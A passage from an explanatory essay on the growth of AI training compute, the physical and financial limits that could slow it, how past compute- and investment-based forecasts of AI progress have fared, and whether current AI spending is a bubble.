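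| Effective compute | About 10 | 15 to 17.5, by multiplying the two rows above |

Genewein and colleagues multiplied 1.5 × 2.5 × 3 to get 11.25 and rounded it down to 10 to be cautious. The figure does seem cautious compared with Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown by a factor of four to six a year since 2020 (90% interval). For AI models of all kinds since 2010, it finds growth of 4.4 times a year, which is closer to the DeepMind figure. All these rates are less certain for the past two years, because companies have published less about their largest models.

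Epoch AI's figure of 2.5 for the computing power of new chips differs from the 2.5 for spending because it includes a factor of 1.49 from better chips. Spending on chips has therefore grown by only about 2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7 times a year. That matches the growth in the big technology companies' investment, which Epoch AI estimated in May at about 70% a year. The cost of a leading training run has been growing much faster, at 3.5 times a year, which can happen only while the leading developers take a growing share of the world's chips.

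### What could slow compute before 2030?

At the end of 2025, the leading AI developers still had room to increase their share of the world's AI compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. The rest went to running other companies' models, recommending videos and advertisements, and scientific work.

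Epoch AI illustrates how quickly that room could run out. If two companies with 20% of the world's compute quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples, they will have about 80% of it within five years. If the stock instead grows 2.5 times a year, the rate at which new capacity has been growing, they will get there in about three. After that, their compute could grow no faster than the world's. To keep it growing fourfold a year, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Three doublings would bring it to $8 trillion in 2030, or around 7% of what the world economy now produces. Epoch AI concluded that compute scaling "is not sustainable unless the world fundamentally changes soon". Its dashboard, however, describes present trends as set to continue through 2030. Both can be right only if AI greatly raises economic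 growth or if the slowdown comes right at the end of the decade.

The combined computing power of newly produced chips grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, but growth has since slowed to 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Electricity sets another limit. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects more than 10 in 2027. AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York State, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt site takes about two years to build, so forecasters can already see the largest sites of 2028 being planned or built. The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing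 power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and at that pace it would reach about 6 million H100s by then. Growth will therefore slow unless another company builds a larger site.

Developers have also increased training compute by training for longer. Training runs have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year, according to Epoch AI. It thinks runs of more than about nine months are rarely worthwhile, and that the longest runs will reach this limit around 2027. If nothing else changed, training compute would then grow about 3.6 times a year instead of 5. Companies could make up the difference by using more chips at once, but this would use up the spare capacity sooner.

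The supply of text is a less definite limit. In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that developers would exhaust the public stock of human writing between 2026 and 2032. Genewein and colleagues think developers may get past this fairly smoothly by training models on data they generate while attempting tasks. This suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers. It is less clear what would replace text in subjects where nobody can check an answer quickly.

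Whether investors will keep paying is harder to forecast than any of the physical limits. Epoch AI expected five big technology companies to start investing more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, which would require them to borrow or raise money elsewhere. So far lenders have been willing. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the plan, much of it arranged before sales took off. By the autumn of 2026 the company had committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on compute, according to Nolan. These contracts are a better guide to the next few years than a forecast of spending, but companies can renegotiate them if sales disappoint, and it is still unclear whether the investment is a bubble.

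### If spending stops growing

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it rises a thousandfold in three years. If spending stayed level from now on, chips would still improve by a factor of 1.5 a year and algorithms by a factor of 3, so effective compute would grow by a factor of 4.5 a year, or about 4 after the same cautious rounding. A thousandfold rise would then take five years. On these figures, progress would slow when spending levels off, though many people expect it to stop.

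The true delay could be much longer, because researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and experiments need compute. Whitfill and colleagues model this link with an equation economists use for the production of ideas:

growth rate of algorithms = k × growth rate of experimental compute

Growth rates here are measured on a log scale, so growth by a factor of 4 a year is twice as fast as growth by a factor of 2. In the DeepMind figures, compute grows by a factor of 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 a year and algorithms improve by a factor of 3, which makes k about 0.83. If spending stays level, compute grows by a factor of only 1.5 a year, and the same k implies that algorithms improve by a factor of about 1.4 a year.

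| Assumption | Chips | Spending | Algorithms | Effective compute, per year | Time for a thousandfold rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trends continue | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 | About 10 | 3 years |
| Spending level, algorithms unaffected | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | About 4 | 5 years |
| Spending level, algorithms slow too | 1.5 | 1 | 1.4 | About 2 | 9 years |

So the delay is two or six years, depending on how strongly algorithmic progress depends on experiments. The third case would take some months to set in, because algorithms would keep improving quickly for a while as a result of earlier experiments.

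The supply of computing would also keep growing if spending on new chips levelled off, because companies keep the chips they already have. If sales of computing power have been growing 2.5 times a year, and a constant budget then buys 1.5 times as much computing power each year, the world's stock still grows about 1.9 times in the first year and 1.7 times in the second, as long as few chips wear out. Rents should fall as the stock grows, which could benefit companies that rent chips from others.

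### What a slowdown would do to task length

Effective compute is hard for most people to interpret, so many forecasters use a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR records how long skilled people take to complete software tasks, then finds a model's "time horizon", the length of task it succeeds at 50% of the time. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) estimates GPT-4's time horizon at four minutes. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

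Whitfill and colleagues derived how a compute slowdown would affect AI's time horizon, the length of tasks AI can complete. They assume that the horizon depends only on effective compute, and that algorithms improve in step with experiments. The horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, which under these assumptions requires the two to be proportional on a logarithmic scale. Halving compute's growth rate would therefore halve the horizon's, and the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

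They then applied this to OpenAI's forecast of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. On the old trend, AI would reach a 50% success rate in 2029 on tasks that take a person a month. With the slowdown, it would reach that rate in 2033. An 80% success rate would be delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the time needed to reach them falls in the slow period.

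In their data for OpenAI, compute and the horizon grew at nearly the same rate, so if spending stayed level and compute grew only 1.5-fold a year, the horizon would double about every 20 months. Going from tasks that take a working week to tasks that take a month would then take about three and a half years instead of 14 months.

The evidence for this model is thin. Past data can't test it, because compute grew steadily throughout the period METR covers, and steady growth fits many rules equally well, as it did with Moore's law and Wright's. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose developers used the same algorithms throughout each family. The horizon rose with compute along roughly the same slope in both families over about four orders of magnitude, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation. But the trend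 flattened somewhat for the largest models, and most of the horizons were estimated from other tests. The comparison also tests only the effect of compute when algorithms stay the same, so it can't show that algorithms would improve more slowly if companies had less compute for experiments.

METR's time-horizon measure is limited by its set of 228 tasks. All are in software or close to it, and few would take a person more than a day. The best models now often finish work of that length, so their estimated horizons depend on a handful of tasks. A forecast of when AI will do a month's work therefore extends the trend well beyond the tasks anyone has tested. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* also criticises the statistics behind METR's plot, reanalysing the data and fitting new models.

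The largest disagreement is over whether compute is what limits research. Whitfill and colleagues leave researchers' labour out of their main model, which they say rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve algorithms so quickly that progress accelerates without more chips. If AI can replace researchers, a company with a constant supply of chips could put far more labour into choosing which experiments to run. Algorithms might then improve faster while compute growth slowed, and the table above would be too pessimistic. Sceptics point out that companies already use most of their research compute for experiments and other exploratory work rather than final runs, and that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so large-scale tests are still needed.

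There is some evidence that the first change has begun. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling about every month. But the agents use chips that could otherwise run the experiments they are meant to improve. A clean test would measure how fast a leading company's algorithms improved while its compute stayed level for a year or two. Chinese developers with few advanced chips come closest to this, but they can learn from the leaders' papers and train on the output of the leaders' models, so their progress doesn't show how fast a leader would improve under the same limits.

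## How have forecasts based on compute and investment turned out?

A forecast based on compute or investment can be wrong about the input, meaning how much companies will spend or how large a training run they will attempt. It can also be wrong about the link, which is what that input will achieve. These errors can cancel out, as they did in the 2003 estimate for self-driving cars, so we need to check the input and the link separately to score a forecast fairly.

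### Did compute grow as forecast?

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) showed that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. OpenAI's researchers thought this growth could continue for "several more years", partly because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars.

The trend broke almost immediately. A later forum post, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten. Growth then resumed at about fivefold a year, less than half the old rate. If the trend had held, the largest training run in July 2025 would have used about 5 × 10^29 operations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4 that month, used about 5 × 10^26, a thousandth as many. At fivefold a year, closing that gap would take a little over four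 years.

Lohn and Musser (2022), of CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, had explained in *AI and Compute* why the trend could not last. At the cloud prices of the time, a training run that kept to the trend would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. By May 2023 it would have cost more than the search for the Higgs boson ($13 billion), and by June 2026 more than annual US GDP. Even if compute per dollar had doubled every two years, the last of these dates would have moved only to May 2027. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, if it had not already.

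Lohn and Musser were right about the break in the trend, but they underestimated the growth in compute that followed. They expected progress to depend far more on better algorithms and hardware than on massive increases in compute. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* added that demand for the largest models seemed to be slowing. Since then, compute has kept growing fivefold a year, and demand has outrun supply. Lohn and Musser used the Apollo programme as one yardstick for an extreme budget. At its peak, the programme took a share of the economy worth about $450 billion a year when they wrote. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together expect to invest much more than that in 2026, most of it in AI.

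### Did compute achieve what forecasters expected?

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her "biological anchors" are estimates of how much computation it took to produce intelligence in nature, from about 10^24 operations for one human brain growing to adulthood to about 10^41 for the whole of evolution. She spread her probability over this range, projected when a developer could afford each amount, and arrived at a median of about 2050.

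We can't judge that date yet, but we can check some of her assumptions. She expected a developer to spend $1 billion on a single training run in 2025. OpenAI's final runs cost about $480 million in 2024, and the cost of a leading run was growing 3.5-fold a year, so she was close. She was much less accurate about algorithms, which she expected to halve the compute needed for a given result every two to three years. Recently they have done so about every eight months.

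The range of the anchors matters even more, because it covers 17 orders of magnitude, which would take 17 years to cross even if effective compute grew tenfold a year. In 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040. She cited faster progress than she had expected, and had lowered her estimate of how much training such a system would need. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the think tank RAND, notes that at recent growth rates the central estimate of such models is around 2030.

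In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI based a forecast on scaling laws instead of estimates of the brain's computation. Their Direct Approach estimates how much compute a model would need before nobody could tell its writing from a person's, even over a long passage. This is an upper limit, because an AI might do a job well without imitating people perfectly. The central dates fall in the 2030s, so it is too early to check them. The scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, and they don't cover training models to reason, which has produced much of the progress since 2024.

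David Owen, also of Epoch AI, tested the link on its own in 2024 by using the scores of smaller models to predict those of models trained with ten times as much compute. His predictions were off by about 6 percentage points for the average of a set of hard language tasks, but by about 18 points for individual tasks. Forecasters can therefore roughly predict the next model's overall performance, but can predict its particular abilities much less accurately.

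Epoch AI's GATE model (2025) combines such estimates with a model of the economy in which investors choose how much to spend. On its default settings, investors who foresaw the returns would already have been spending trillions of dollars a year, much more than real investors have spent. Epoch AI offered GATE as a way to explore assumptions, so the gap may mean only that real investors are less certain of the returns than investors in the model.

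### Two forecasts of AI by 2027

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*. *How did Leo do* (2026) recounts that he predicted trillion-dollar computing clusters and artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment in 2026, and the actual figure is close to twice that. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) graded eight of his main predictions and found three on track, two open, two too early to judge, and one wrong, his prediction that openly released models would fade.

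Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), checked the story's numerical predictions and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace.

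*AI 2027*'s forecasts of inputs were its most accurate. Compute grew mostly on pace, and OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, compared with a forecast of $18 billion. The main exception may be the largest training run. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, the story describes a public model trained with 10^27 operations. The largest known run is half that size, or about five months behind at the present rate of growth.

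The worst score was for "uplift", the speed-up that a company's research gets from its own AI. Second Thoughts, a newsletter, pointed out that uplift stood at only 17% of the prediction. Nine months later the same forecasting group put uplift five months ahead of the story's timeline. The swing partly reflects faster progress, but it also shows how hard uplift is to measure. The earlier score was low mainly because the graders had revised down their estimate for early 2025.

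People who predicted AI's abilities well have also underestimated AI companies' sales. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scored forecasts that 421 people, most of them young AI professionals, made around the start of that year, and Cotra came third. The median forecast for the top AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion.

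| Forecast | Inputs | Prediction | Outcome by December 2026 | Larger error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2018) | Compute of the largest runs since 2012 | Doubling every 3.4 months could last several more years | Broke by 2021; a thousandfold short by 2025 | Input |
| Cotra (2020, revised 2022) | Brain estimates, chip prices, algorithms, spending | Transformative AI: median 2050, then 2040 | Not due; spending about right, algorithms much faster | Link |
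| Lohn and Musser (2022) | Cloud prices, chip supply | Trend breaks by about 2024; progress relies less on compute | Trend broke; compute still grew fivefold a year | Input, after the break |
| Direct Approach (2023) | Scaling laws, compute trends | Central dates in the 2030s | Not due; left out gains from reasoning | Link, so far |
| Owen (2024) | Compute and scores of past models | Average scores predictable from compute | Off by 6 points on average, 18 for single tasks | Link (the only part tested) |
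| Aschenbrenner (2024) | Compute, algorithms, investment | AGI by 2027; $500 billion invested in 2026 | Nearly $1 trillion invested; AGI not due | Input, so far |
| GATE (2025) | Compute, automation, investors' choices | Trillions a year already worth investing | Under about $1 trillion a year | Input |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) | Compute trends, task lengths, judgement | AI takes over AI research in 2027 | Not due; compute near pace, uplift far behind, then ahead | Link |

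Unlike these forecasts, a small test that Epoch AI ran in November 2026 examined whether AGI had arrived. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, six models, including the two that lead its index of abilities, attempted real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

By 2025, compute was about four years behind OpenAI's 2018 trend line, the largest input error that can be expressed in years. In forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive, errors in spending have shifted the dates by a few months to a year or two, while disagreement about how inputs lead to advanced AI has shifted them by a decade or more. The input errors also had no consistent direction, since compute fell far short of OpenAI's trend but investment ran well ahead of Aschenbrenner's figure.

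### What has changed forecasters' minds?

Most forecasters now expect advanced AI sooner than they used to. Sarma and colleagues report that in 2020, users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected AGI in about 2070, and by early 2026 they expected it in about 2033, though the definition used sets a fairly low bar. In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and prediction markets also tend to move after major model releases. Researchers and forecasters both seem to respond to what they see models do.

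The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, publishes the reasons for its forecasts. It forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because of new models and measured task lengths. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that by August he had moved it to November 2027. Eli Lifland's median was then January 2030 and Brendan Halstead's was January 2029, although all three were using the same model.

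Their favourite simple method uses no figure for money or compute. Call the speed-up that AI gives to programmers the uplift, so that an uplift of 2 means they work twice as fast. The method takes the part above 1 and assumes that it doubles at a steady rate:

months to an automated coder = doubling time × log2((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo estimated the current uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time at five months. Those estimates give a wait of 5 × log2(19), or about 21 months, ending in May 2028. If the current uplift were only 1.04, the lowest figure he thought plausible, the same formula would give spring 2030.

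The group also tried revenue and task length as starting points, and Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three. He found this reassuring, but he had supplied the assumptions for each method himself, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have been unconsciously inclined to confirm what they already believed.

The largest change came in November, again because of observed progress. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the most aggressive in the group, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%.

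Everyone who wrote the update now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are large changes to base mainly on one estimate about one company. METR said it would not be surprised by any rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and at 1.3 times, AI would account for only about a 1.2-fold speed-up.

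New investment data can explain very little of these changes during 2026. Halstead said in August that the group had not updated its input series since the previous December, even though he now expected more capital spending than he had then. Over a longer period, compute is part of the reason that models such as Cotra's now give earlier dates.

Forecasters have also sometimes become more cautious when rising inputs brought smaller gains than they expected. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought that models might manage eight-hour tasks by August 2025, because companies were greatly increasing their training. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he observed that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's had brought no very large jump. The length of tasks that models could manage was doubling every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days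 but much slower than he had considered possible.

### What would the spending have to earn?

Investment can still be evidence of what investors believe. Sarma and colleagues describe it as an implicit forecast by people with money at stake. Total capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI estimates is almost 1% of world output. The technology companies that lead this spending now devote most of their operating profits to it.

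The AI laboratories' sales are growing quickly but are still small compared with that figure. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. Its spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, close to its second-quarter sales of $11.6 billion. OpenAI spent about $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, more than its sales of around $13 billion. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

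A rough calculation gives the sales that investors in AI need. If $1 trillion of data centres and chips lasts five years and investors want a 10% annual return, they need about $264 billion a year. If electricity, staff and other costs take half of sales, customers must pay about $530 billion a year for what this equipment produces. The combined sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were running at about $30 billion a year at the end of 2025. If those sales kept growing nearly fivefold a year, as in 2025, they would reach $530 billion in under two years. If they only doubled each year, that would take more than four years, and by then most of the chips would be close to worn out.

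The laboratories do not have to earn the full $530 billion a year, because they use only part of the world's AI chips. Even the full amount is only about 1% of what the world pays in wages, so an investor can believe that AI will do that much useful work without believing that AGI is near. If companies kept spending $1 trillion a year for five years, the amount to be earned would rise to about $2.6 trillion a year, or over 4% of wages, which would require much wider automation.

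Companies may also invest out of fear. Suppose a company would lose $1 trillion of its value if a rival built AGI and it had nothing comparable. Even if it thought this only 10% likely, it could sensibly spend up to $100 billion to remove the risk. How much a company invests therefore depends on both how much it could lose and how likely it thinks AGI is, and an outsider cannot separate the two.

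### Is it a bubble?

People who call the spending a bubble point first to the gap between investment and sales. Chips lose their value within a few years, so sales must grow soon to justify the investment. Some of the money also circulates within the industry, so that one laboratory's costs are another's revenue. Anthropic, for example, agreed to pay its rival xAI up to $15 billion a year to rent computing. Companies are also starting to borrow, and Anthropic has committed to future spending that is many times its yearly sales.

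The usual comparison is with the telecoms boom of the late 1990s. American companies borrowed heavily to lay fibre-optic cable, and executives repeated a claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman of AT&T found that it was roughly doubling every year. By 2002 only a few per cent of the new fibre was carrying traffic. Global Crossing and WorldCom went bankrupt that year, and investors in telecoms shares had lost around $2 trillion. Yet traffic kept growing, the cheap cable helped make online video possible, and by 2010 most American adults had broadband at home.

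A forecaster who took the cable-laying as a sign that the internet would come into wide use would have been right, but would have lost heavily by buying the cable companies' shares. The claimed doubling time of internet traffic was also almost the same as that of AI training compute in OpenAI's 2018 trend, which was 3.4 months, or about 103 days. In both cases people projected a short burst of growth too far, and slower growth continued for years afterwards.

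Those who reject the bubble argument point out that customers are already using the new capacity. Most of the fibre that telecoms companies laid went unused, whereas AI chips are so scarce that the price of renting them rose in early 2026. The telecoms companies also depended on debt, while most of the companies building AI capacity are among the most profitable in the world. This argument is strong for 2026 but weaker for 2028, because today's rental prices are weak evidence of what demand will be when the data centres now under construction open.

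A crash would also do more harm to AI than the telecoms crash did to the internet. Buried cable lasts for decades, and new owners could buy it cheaply and use it. Chips wear out or become obsolete much sooner, and each new generation of models has so far needed more compute than the last. A forecaster who expects a crash should therefore expect advanced AI to arrive later, even if they are confident it will arrive.

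### When forecasts and investment feed each other

Forecasts of AI progress help raise the money needed to make them come true. OpenAI's researchers measured how models improved with size, and their results helped persuade investors to pay for larger ones. The larger models performed better, which made the next forecast more credible and the next investment easier to raise. Anyone who extrapolates growth in compute is therefore partly assuming that investors will keep believing such forecasts.

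Sarma and colleagues call forecasts based on investment circular, because the companies that invest the most money often make the boldest predictions too. In 2025, Anthropic predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, while the company was raising money to build it. An investor may take that prediction as a reason to invest, and a forecaster may then count the investment as further evidence for the prediction.

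Counting the same evidence more than once can change a forecast a great deal. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. She then learns that laboratory leaders expect it, that investors are spending as if they do, and that a respected model predicts it. Suppose each piece of news is twice as likely if AGI is coming by 2030 as if it isn't. If the three are independent, they multiply the odds by eight, to 2 to 1, and the chance rises to 67%. If the investors and modellers are repeating what the laboratories told them, the odds only double, to 1 to 2, and the chance rises to 33%.

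A forecast can also lead people to act in ways that stop it from coming true. Lifland and colleagues responded to their own November forecast by calling for companies to pause or slow frontier development, followed by an international agreement. If companies and governments did this, the AI that the group expects in 2027 would come later. But the November forecast covers only what would happen without a substantial deliberate slowdown. The group had adopted a similar condition in August because it thought such forecasts were more informative than ones that also factor in the chance of a slowdown. If such a slowdown happens, nobody will be able to score the November forecast because its condition will not have been met, as with the 1976 plan for fusion.
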